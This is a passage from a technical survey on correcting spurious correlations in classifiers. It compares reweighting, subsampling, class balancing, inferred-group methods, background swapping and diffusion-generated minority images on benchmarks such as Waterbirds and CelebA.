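The fourth recipe comes from a more general idea called importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe it as follows: if examples follow a distribution $p$ and we want them to represent another distribution $q$, we weight each one by $q/p$. Choosing four equal groups as $q$ gives the textbook weights above. But label and background are also independent if we choose the product of their separate frequencies, which gives

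$$w(y,b) = \frac{p(y)\,p(b)}{p(y,b)}$$

for an image with label $y$ and background type $b$. After this reweighting, 23.2% of the total weight still belongs to waterbirds and 74.1% to land backgrounds, exactly as before. These independence weights suit someone who expects waterbirds to stay as rare as they are in the training data but to turn up anywhere.

| Group | Training images | Equal-group weight | Independence weight | Images kept by subsampling |
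|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.51 | 5.18 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.41 | 14.73 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 0.27 | 56 |

The four recipes all give zero mutual information but differ in nearly everything else, including how common waterbirds are. The label's entropy is 1 bit with equal groups and stays at its original 0.782 bits with independence weights.

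### Effective sample size

Weighting also has a statistical cost. If a few images carry most of the weight, an average over the dataset is about as unreliable as an average over a much smaller one. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. For independent values with variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted mean has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$ gives

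$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For equal-group weights, the formula simplifies to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g} = \frac{16}{\frac{1}{3498} + \frac{1}{184} + \frac{1}{56} + \frac{1}{1057}} \approx 652$$

Independence weights add up to 4,795 and their squares to about 19,295, so their effective sample size is about 1,190. It is higher because these weights don't also make waterbirds as common as landbirds. Subsampling leaves 224 images with equal weight, so its effective sample size is 224.

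The effective sample size under equal-group weights depends most on the smallest group. Another 56 waterbirds on land would raise it from 652 to about 1,030, while another 3,498 landbirds on land would raise it only to 656.

This calculation describes the precision of a weighted average. A trained network is not an average, so subsampling may not be the worst choice, even though it looks far worse than the others here. The effective sample size also doesn't show how well each group is represented. With any of these recipes, the network has only 56 different waterbirds on land to learn from.

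### Why weights can lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton tested whether class weights change what a deep network finally learns. They trained networks on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights had a large effect on the predictions. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images labelled "dog" was no longer clearly related to the class weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

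An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing images from one class noticeably changed the final predictions, and weighting did not undo the change. A later re-run, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reports consistent results.

The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training image correctly. From then on, it can keep lowering the loss just by growing its parameters, which makes all its predictions more confident. Suppose an image lies a distance $m$ on the correct side of the decision boundary and the parameters have overall size $s$. With the usual logistic loss, the image's weighted loss is then roughly

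$$w\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln w}{s}\right)}$$

A weight of $w$ therefore has the same effect as moving the image closer to the boundary by $(\ln w)/s$. For a weight of 62, this shift is about 0.4 when $s$ is 10, but only 0.004 when $s$ is 1,000. As $s$ grows, the boundary approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is as far as possible from the nearest training images of both classes. That solution depends on where the images lie, not on their weights. An L2 penalty keeps $s$ from growing, so it preserves part of the weights' effect.

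Daniel Soudry and others had proved this for linear classifiers. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training and to very wide networks. The proof is especially simple for the linear case with a squared loss. Each training image moves the parameters along a direction fixed by its own pixels, and its weight changes only how far they move. The parameters can therefore change only by combinations of the training images. If there are more parameters than images, and no image is a combination of others, exactly one reachable setting of the parameters fits every label, so every weighting that drives the training error to zero ends at that setting.

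Zhai and colleagues illustrated this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also showed that regularisation (anything that limits how closely the model fits the data, such as an L2 penalty) helps only if it is strong enough to lower training accuracy noticeably.

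These results concern the limit of very long training, so they don't rule out gains when training stops earlier or uses heavy regularisation. The group DRO improvements in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper came from strongly regularised networks.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how network size affects worst-group accuracy. They used loss weights inverse to group size throughout. A network is overparameterised if it has far more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. On CelebA, their smallest network reached 74.4% in the worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations,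 but at most 57.6% with enough combinations to fit every training image. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a network has to memorise. To fit every training image, the network can use the background for most of them and memorise the exceptions through incidental details that don't carry over to new images, or it can use the bird and memorise the images in which the bird is hard to recognise. They hypothesise that training favours whichever solution needs less memorising.

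In Waterbirds, the background points to the wrong label in 240 training images, or 5.0%. If every image is equally hard to memorise, relying on the background takes less memorisation than relying on the bird features whenever those features are misleading in more than 5% of images. Weighting the 240 images more heavily doesn't change this comparison, because it doesn't change how many images must be memorised.

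Simulations support this account. With 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in majority groups, and a core feature that was much noisier than the spurious one, small models reached 71.5% accuracy on the worst group, while large models levelled off at about 45%. When all groups were the same size, large models did better than small ones. Sagawa and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that a sufficiently overparameterised classifier can misclassify at least two-thirds of the worst group. However, the proof assumes about 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, a much higher ratio than the 19 to 1 in Waterbirds.

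### Why discarding images can work better

Subsampling does change the number of exceptions. The background points to the wrong label in half of the 224 images in the balanced set, so a model that relied on the background would have to memorise 112 images. Relying on the bird requires less memorisation as long as the bird is recognisable in more than half of the images.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained on subsampled data, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy instead of lower. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, while the best network trained on all the images with reweighting reached 74.4%. Their average accuracies were almost the same, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

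Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a different explanation, based on outliers. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the outermost examples, and a larger sample usually has more extreme ones. For example, the highest of 3,498 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 56 is about 2.2 above. If two classes of these sizes differ in a single feature, the boundary lies halfway between their outermost examples, so it ends up about 0.65 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Cutting the larger class to 56 examples restores the symmetry.

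With four groups of unequal size, the boundary tilts instead of shifting, so it depends partly on the spurious feature. These effects occur only when the distributions have tails. In a uniform distribution, which has none, the outermost examples lie close to the edge whether the sample is large or small, so discarding data does not help.

To see whether this could apply to real images, Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on a balanced subsample of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88%, and from 66% to 89% when they kept only the four main directions of variation in the network's features. On CelebA it rose from 36% to 83%, though average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. The features did have tails. These results are compatible with the outlier theory but don't test it very well, because the memorisation account also predicts that balancing will help.

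In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods on four datasets. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of training settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. One of the datasets, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions.

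| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | −9.4 |
| Weighted sampling by class | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | −6.5 |
| Subsampling by class | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | −8.5 |
| Weighted sampling by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | −12.0 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | −1.5 |
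| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | −10.3 |

The last column gives the change in percentage points, averaged over the datasets, when Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping. The changes match the theory well. Weighted sampling by group lost 12 points and subsampling by group lost 1.5. With full tuning, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on every dataset, so subsampling's main advantage was that it needed less careful tuning. It was also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for weighted sampling.

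Ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds here, compared with 60% to 75% in most other studies. Much of the difference probably comes from using group labels to choose the settings and the stopping point, so a lot of the benefit attributed to balancing may come from tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 points for weighted sampling by group and 10.4 points for subsampling by group.

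The best run with weighted sampling by group on Waterbirds stopped after only three epochs and used the strongest L2-type penalty they tried. The best run with subsampling by group lasted about 175 epochs. Idrissi and colleagues point out that weighted sampling with early stopping is itself a kind of subsampling. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ images, the expected number of different images seen is

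$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

For Waterbirds this means that after three epochs the network has seen about 64% of the landbirds on land, while it has seen each waterbird on land about 64 times. (For CelebA, they report that the network sees 44% of majority images in three epochs. Their formula gives that figure after one epoch, and more than 80% after three.)

MultiNLI was the exception, with group DRO beating both forms of group balancing by more than 8 points. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation, so relying on negation doesn't help a classifier much. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing corrects too much for such a mild problem, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights according to each group's loss.

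Simple balancing has also performed well in more recent work on text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers trained on documents from several sources, such as clinical notes from two sites that record drug abuse at different rates. A classifier may learn to recognise the site and base its prediction on that site's usual rate. The toolkit includes nineteen methods, and removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline.

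### Balancing classes instead of groups

Group balancing requires somebody to record the background of every training image, while class balancing requires only the class labels. Class balancing gives landbirds and waterbirds equal weight but doesn't change the mix of backgrounds within each class, so about 5% of each class still has the opposite background.

Class balancing therefore does not remove the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, it raises the mutual information between label and background from 0.538 to 0.713 bits. On CelebA, it raises the mutual information between hair colour and gender from 0.084 to 0.184 bits. This is partly because a label is more uncertain when its classes are evenly split, but the share of that uncertainty removed by knowing the background or gender also rises, from 69% to 71% on Waterbirds and from 14% to 18% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy does not simply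 follow mutual information, however. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, weighted sampling by class raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, most clearly on CivilComments, from 61.3% to 67.5%.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, examined how this depends on the method. They compared three ways of balancing classes:

- subsetting, which discards random images from the larger class until both are the same size;
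- upsampling, which draws both classes equally often;
- upweighting, which multiplies the smaller class's loss by the ratio of the class sizes.

They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a pretrained image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on CivilComments. Each result comes from three runs. Unlike Idrissi and colleagues, they used standard settings and no early stopping, and on CelebA they trained about three times as long as usual.

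On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting both led to what LaBonte and colleagues call a "catastrophic collapse", in which worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. The classes in these two datasets are more unequal (5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1) than in Waterbirds (3.3 to 1). LaBonte and colleagues believe the collapse comes from overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA. Each of these images appears in training far more often than an image of a dark-haired person, and the network eventually memorises it. Carefully timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

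Whether subsetting helps depends on whether the larger class contains a rare group. In CelebA, the larger class is dark-haired people, who are about evenly split between women and men. Discarding most of them left no group rare within that class and raised the share of blond men in the dataset from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improved. In Waterbirds, the larger class is landbirds, which includes one of the two rare groups. Cutting it to the size of the waterbird class reduced landbirds on water from 184 images to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. Idrissi and colleagues advised against all subsampling by class, which now looks too broad.

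LaBonte and colleagues also propose a mixture, which discards images from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2 to 1, and then draws both classes equally often. On Waterbirds, a 2-to-1 mixture keeps about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 when the classes are cut to equal size. The sampler then draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often when no images are discarded. A variant that kept all the images and only adjusted the sampling rates did worse.

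The mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy of the class-balancing methods on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA it made the collapse less severe, but subsetting was best, at 74.1%. The advantage on Waterbirds is small, given that upsampling reached 79.9% and the worst group in the test set has only 642 images. The best ratio also differed between datasets, so users have to choose it for each one. LaBonte and colleagues found that choosing it by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

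Subsetting, upsampling, upweighting and the mixture all give the same mutual information between label and background, apart from random variation in which images remain. This mutual information does not change during training. Yet worst-group accuracy differed between the methods and, for two of them, fell steeply as training continued.

In the same experiments, LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with a suitable form of class balancing. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse. Sagawa and colleagues trained small networks and linear classifiers, so their earlier warning about network size may not apply to large, fully fine-tuned pretrained models.

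LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's images were spread in the network's internal features, using the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix. Even with balanced classes, the minority group within a class was more spread out than the majority group in all but one run. A wider spread may make a group harder to learn from the same number of examples.

### Reweighting with inferred groups

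When the groups are unlabelled, a common approach is to guess them from a trained network's behaviour. Older methods look for images the network gets wrong early in training, so they depend on stopping at the right moment, and finding that moment usually requires group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead waits until the network fits every image. The idea is that the network has memorised the minority images and memorised predictions are fragile.

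The procedure blurs every training image and checks whether the predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, the label changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class by whether the predicted label changed and trained a new network, sampling the four resulting groups equally often.

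| Sampling | Mutual information | Worst-group accuracy | Test images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.54 bits | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Equal inferred groups | 0.24 bits | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Equal true groups | 0 bits | 85.8% | 92.3% |

The mutual information for the inferred groups can be calculated from the percentages above, and it stays well above zero because some of the guesses are wrong. About half of the 76 waterbirds whose label changed were on water, so they took up much of the weight meant for waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rises as mutual information falls, but each figure comes from a single training run on one dataset.

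The experiment is also weaker evidence of memorisation than it first appears. The blur removes fine detail and leaves broad areas of colour, so it hides the bird more than the background. Any network that relies partly on the background would tend to switch to the label associated with the background, whether or not it had memorised the image. Blurring minority images that the network had never seen but classified correctly would help separate the two explanations.

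Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, also infer groups, but update them using the network they are training instead of a separate one. They split the training images at the median of a confidence score and penalise the network if it performs differently on the two halves. They then refit the final layer on a group-balanced validation set. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across benchmarks, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Most of the earlier results come from other papers with their own training protocols, so the 3-point gap is hard to interpret.

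Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid guessing groups and give each image its own weight. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Their method, POTER, works in four steps:

1. Build a reference set from the validation images of the minority groups, whose labels are known.
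2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training images onto the reference images, where the cost is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network.
3. For each training image $i$, calculate $f_i$, which is how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for slightly more.
4. Give the image a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal.

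A waterbird on open water is far from the reference waterbirds, which are all on land, so it gets a low weight. A waterbird whose background is part water and part land gets a higher weight. The average weights on Waterbirds were 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. With these weights, about 0.05 bits of mutual information remain between label and background. If every image had its group's average weight, the effective sample size would be about 1,340. The actual size is lower because weights also vary widely within groups.

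POTER's worst-group accuracy was 90.9%, about the same as for group DRO (90.6%), which needs a group label for every training image. POTER's advantage is clearer when some labels are wrong. Methods that favour images with a high loss also favour mislabelled images, which tend to have a high loss. After Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, group DRO fell to 52.2% and POTER only to 85.3%. When 60% of the labels were flipped in the minority groups alone, POTER reached 78.3%, while a competing method designed for wrong labels fell to 7.5%.

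POTER still weights the loss, so in principle its weights could also lose their effect in a large network that trains for long enough. It also depends on a clean and representative validation set. For Waterbirds, 133 validation images alone determine which waterbirds get a high weight.

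## How to mix backgrounds across classes, and how it goes wrong

Background mixing moves birds onto new backgrounds, so any of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set can appear on land. Reweighting cannot add to the 56 that already do. Mixing breaks the link between background and label without relying on those few images, and it can work even if the training set has none. The drawback is that the network trains on artificial images, which can have new spurious features.

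### From mask to trained classifier

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain a mask that marks which pixels of each image belong to the object.
2. Choose a new background for each object.
3. Paste the object onto it.
4. Train a classifier on the new images in the ordinary way.
5. Test it on unaltered images.

If the mask $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, pasting the object from image $x$ onto background $b$ gives

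$$x' = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Mask values between 0 and 1 along the outline make the edge softer.

Backgrounds in Waterbirds are easy to mix because its bird photographs come with masks. For other datasets, Roder and Schweighofer offer a method that takes less work than outlining every object by hand. They laid a 16-by-16 grid over 287 of the 4,795 training images, marked the patches that contained a bird, and trained a small network to mark the patches in the rest.

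The new backgrounds can be scenes that never contained a bird, or other training images with the bird removed. Removing a bird leaves a hole, which Roder and Schweighofer filled with an image-completion network. Simpler fillings, such as the image's average colour or its own pixels in scrambled order, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. The filled hole may still show the old bird's outline, but this doesn't matter much if we choose backgrounds without regard to the label, because the outline is then unrelated to the new bird.

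### How much to mix

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes the most direct swap for Waterbirds, which replaces every land background with a water background and vice versa, always taking the new background from the same training, validation or test split. This is a good way to make pairs of images that differ only in their backgrounds. It would not fix the training set, because swapping every background only reverses the correlation between bird type and background.

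Suppose two classes are equally large and 95% of backgrounds match the label. If we replace each background by one of the opposite type with probability $q$, the share that match becomes

$$a = 0.95(1-q) + 0.05q = 0.95 - 0.9q$$

and the mutual information between label and background type is

$$I(Y;B) = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

| Swap probability $q$ | Backgrounds that match the label | Mutual information |
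|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 0.1 | 86% | 0.42 bits |
| 0.25 | 72.5% | 0.15 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 27.5% | 0.15 bits |
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 bits |

The first few swaps have the largest effect. Swapping one background in ten removes about 42% of the information, and swapping one in four removes almost 80%. Beyond one in two, more mixing makes the dataset more spurious. At $q = 1$, a network can do as well from backgrounds alone as it could at the start, by learning that water backgrounds indicate landbirds. The turning point is also one in two for Waterbirds, although its classes are unequal, because about 95% of each class has its usual background.

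A safer rule is to draw each new background independently of the old one. If we replace a background with probability $q$ and choose land or water by a coin toss, the share of backgrounds that match the class is $0.95 - 0.45q$, which falls to 50% at $q = 1$ and can't go lower.

Roder and Schweighofer replaced every background and compared ways of choosing the new one. Choosing land and water equally often gave 93.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Drawing from all training backgrounds, about 74% of which are land, gave 93.1%. Both rules reduce the mutual information to zero. The 0.7-point gap is slightly larger than either figure's reported uncertainty (0.4 and 0.6 points), so it is only weak evidence that the first rule is better. The second rule doesn't require recording which backgrounds are land and which are water.

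### Addition and concatenation

Another approach is to give every bird both kinds of background at once. Halder and colleagues tried two versions. Addition sums a whole land scene and a whole water scene, so that both are visible. Concatenation joins half of a land scene to half of a water scene. They then pasted the bird on top, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the mixed images and tested it on unmodified ones. Both versions gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than balancing the groups did.

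Neither version has a swap probability to set wrongly, but the scenes and their arrangement must still be independent of the label. If land were always on the left for landbirds and on the right for waterbirds, the layout would reveal the class, even though every image contained equal amounts of land and water. The type of land would also reveal the class if the land half were always forest for landbirds and always beach for waterbirds.

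Random swapping and concatenation also train a network differently. With random swaps, the network trains on waterbirds against plain land and plain water, and any rule based on the background is wrong half the time. With concatenation, it never trains on a plain background, so it doesn't directly learn to ignore one. This may be harmless for a network that has not yet learned to associate water with waterbirds, but a later result in this section suggests it could matter for one that has.

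### What mixing adds to reweighting

If we swap backgrounds in Waterbirds with $q = 0.5$, about 556 waterbirds appear on land, compared with 56 in the original dataset. If we draw new backgrounds in every epoch, all 1,113 waterbirds soon appear on both land and water. No image needs a large weight, so even if we also weight the two classes equally, the effective sample size is about 3,420, compared with 652 when we weight the four groups equally in the original dataset.

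Mixing also avoids the problem that makes loss weights lose their effect in large networks. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argued that such a network can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions, which are only 5% of the original images. After mixing, half of all images are exceptions. If the backgrounds also change every epoch, the network can't memorise the exceptions.

The contrast is sharpest when a group is missing. Equal-group weights can't be computed for an empty group because that would require dividing by zero. Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 minority images from the Waterbirds training set and trained several methods on the rest. Each figure is an average over five runs.

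| Method | Worst group, all training images | Worst group, minority images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

When the minority images were removed, worst-group accuracy fell by more than 75 points for last-layer retraining and by about one point for background swapping. This is strong evidence that swapping does not depend on those images, though it does depend on the 287 images with marked patches, which the other methods in the table did not use. A 2021 method by Chun-Hao Chang and others, which uses full pixel masks and fills in either the object or its surroundings, also did fairly well without the minority images, at 79.1%.

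*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a similar result for a different technique. Its pre-training regime, which teaches a model to represent birds independently of their backgrounds, kept worst-group accuracy above 90% when every training background matched the label. The regime also outperformed a control trained on the same amount of data, so extra images alone do not explain the gain.

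### Random backgrounds on ImageNet

Mixing backgrounds across classes is an older idea than most of these methods. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 5,045 training images in each. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an automatic segmentation tool, and pasted each one onto a background from an image of a randomly chosen class. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images and another on the originals.

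The network trained on random backgrounds was 17.3 points more accurate on test images with random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate on test images whose backgrounds always came from the next class in the list, which made every background misleading. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that kept the object but treated the background differently. It scored about 15% on backgrounds without objects, where guessing gives 11%.

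Xiao and colleagues also tried more training data and finer classes, but neither reduced reliance on backgrounds by much. Of the remedies they tested, only random backgrounds reduced it more than pretraining on all of ImageNet.

The gains came with lower accuracy on the original images, as we'd expect if backgrounds in ordinary photographs are useful evidence. For about 35% of test images, the network trained on the originals needed the background to classify the image correctly. Xiao and colleagues measured average accuracy over the nine classes, so their experiment doesn't show what happens to the worst group.

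### Recombining images without masks or group labels

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, tried to find the object using only a trained classifier. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and select the images it classifies with the lowest loss.
2. For each of these, compute an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction.
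3. Hide the least important pixels in steps of 20% of the image. The loss stays low at first and then climbs steeply once the hidden area includes something the network needs. The bend in the curve gives the mask.
4. Take the masked part of one image and the rest of an image from another class, combine them, and fill any gaps with the average colour of the batch. The new image keeps the label of the object.
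5. Retrain the network's last layer on the original and the combined images.

Low-loss images come mostly from the majority groups, so most images made by combining their foregrounds and backgrounds across classes belong to minority groups. For example, combining the waterbird from a lake photograph with the forest from a landbird photograph produces a waterbird in a forest.

The mask marks whatever the network relied on, which could be the object or the spurious part. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues therefore tried treating the marked part as each of these on every dataset, and kept the choice with higher worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The method therefore needs group labels for validation, though not for training. The ordinary network's attribution maps gave more weight to birds than to backgrounds on Waterbirds, and more to the digit than to the vehicle on the paper's version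 of Dominoes.

### Generating minority images

Cutting and pasting can only rearrange what is already in the photographs, but diffusion models, which turn text into images by gradually removing noise, can create images of new birds.

*DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) keeps the background and repaints the object. It first teaches the image generator Stable Diffusion a new "word" for each class, using 20 to 40 example images. Given a photograph of a landbird in a forest, for example, a segmentation model then finds the bird, and the generator paints a waterbird in its place. This produces a minority-group image with a real background. A filter removes bad results, and the method adds the remaining images to the original training set.

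On Waterbirds, they repainted 1,300 landbirds as waterbirds, and 769 of the results passed the filter. Since 1,292 of the originals were on land, the training set gained several hundred waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9% without the learned words and 93% with words learned from 30 images. It was lower with 20 or 40 images, so the 4-point gain may partly reflect a lucky choice of 30.

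*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates whole images and uses no group labels, even for validation. It clusters the training images of each class by visual similarity, on the theory that images with the same spurious feature tend to end up together. Each cluster gets its own learned word, and the generator makes more images for small clusters than for large ones. In Waterbirds, some of the small clusters did contain birds on unusual backgrounds, including two clusters with only 25 images each. Others may reflect only an unusual pose or lighting. *SAGE* trains the classifier on the real and generated images together, then retrains its last layer on a separate generated set with equal numbers of images from each group of similar clusters.

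The table compares the three methods and includes the ordinary training result reported with each. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs. In its training set, cats appear with sofas and beds, and dogs appear with benches and bikes. The test set does not follow this pattern.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
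| Ordinary training | 70.8% / 91.6% | 41.7% / 96.0% | 61.3% / 73.9% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.3% / 95.3% | 81.9% / 91.4% | 78.3% / 79.3% |
| Ordinary training | 74.6% / 90.2% | 42.2% / 96.0% | 67.0% / 73.9% |
| DDB | 93.0% / 93.6% | 85.8% / 87.3% | 81.2% / 81.3% |
| Ordinary training | 73.2% / 90.8% | 44.6% / 95.5% | 64.2% / 77.4% |
| SAGE | 89.5% / 93.5% | 85.7% / 90.1% | 79.1% / 82.3% |

All three methods raised worst-group accuracy by a lot on every dataset. Average accuracy rose on Waterbirds and MetaShift but fell by 4.6 to 8.7 points on CelebA, which is a trade-off in sense (c). The Waterbirds averages are probably unweighted, since ordinary training usually scores 97% or 98% when the average is weighted.

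On Waterbirds, however, mixing is not clearly better than simpler methods that use group labels. Last-layer retraining also reached 92.3% when Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues ran it themselves. The case for mixing is stronger on MetaShift, where last-layer retraining reached only 72.8%, and when labelled minority images are scarce.

The generated training images also contribute less to the SAGE result than the table suggests. Without the last-layer step, adding those images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 77.5%, but that comparison used a single random seed, and ordinary training alone varied by about 4 points between runs. Retraining only the last layer on 468 generated images, with no generated images in the main training set, reached 88.6%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the small balanced set, which is closer to reweighting with artificial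 data than to background mixing.

### Blending balanced and unbalanced data

Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, mix data in a different sense. Their method, DISPEL, starts with a small set in which all groups are equally large and a much bigger set that has the spurious correlation. It replaces examples $x$ from the big set, with a chosen probability, by a weighted average with an example $x'$ from the small one:

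$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,x + s\,x'$$

In most of the experiments, $x$ and $x'$ are lists of internal features from a pretrained network, not images, and only the last layer trains on the result of mixing them. When the spurious feature occurs in every class, $x'$ comes from the same class as $x$.

The mixing weight $s$ controls a trade-off between group balance and sample size. At $s = 0$ the network learns from many examples with a strong spurious correlation, while at $s = 1$ it learns from too few balanced examples to avoid fitting their accidental details. Xue and colleagues show this trade-off in a linear model. If we code the background as 1 or −1, the difference between its class averages is proportional to $1-s$. As $s$ grows, the correlation therefore weakens steadily, but the model also puts more weight on random noise. The loss on the minority groups falls at first and then rises,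 and the best value of $s$ is higher when the big set is more strongly biased.

The experiments fit this account. With ten labelled examples per group on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on those 40 examples gave 81.8% worst-group accuracy, while DISPEL gave 89.4%. On CelebA the figures were 72.0% and 86.6%. With as many balanced validation examples as possible, DISPEL's lead on Waterbirds shrank to one point (92.8% against 91.8%), which is within the variation between runs. When both sets came from the training data and the balanced set was as large as possible, DISPEL had no lead on Waterbirds.

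The effect of blending is hard to capture with spuriousness measures. Suppose the background value is exactly 1 or −1 and we mix with $s = 0.3$. The blended value is then 1, 0.4, −0.4 or −1, and the original background can be recovered from any of these. Blending therefore keeps all the mutual information between background and label, unless $s$ is exactly 0.5 or 1. It does change the strength of the signal, which affects how easily a network can use it. Real features are noisy, so the information would fall more gradually in practice, but a measure could still miss much of the benefit.

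Xue and colleagues also study a spurious feature that occurs in only one class. For example, flames are common in ImageNet photographs of lighters but rare in those of other objects. They prove that fine-tuning a linear model on images without flames can't reduce its reliance on flames. As in the earlier proof about reweighting, the parameters can change only by combinations of the training images, so images without flames leave the parameter for flames unchanged. The training images must therefore include flames in other classes, so DISPEL blends images of lighters with flames into images from the other classes.

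This result bears on addition and concatenation. If we code water as 1 and land as −1, a background that is half of each comes to 0, like an image without a flame. In the linear model, a classifier that had already learned to associate water with waterbirds would not unlearn that association from such images, but it would from random swaps. Halder and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, not on the unbalanced Waterbirds data, so their results don't test this. Swapping is probably the better choice for repairing a classifier that is already biased.

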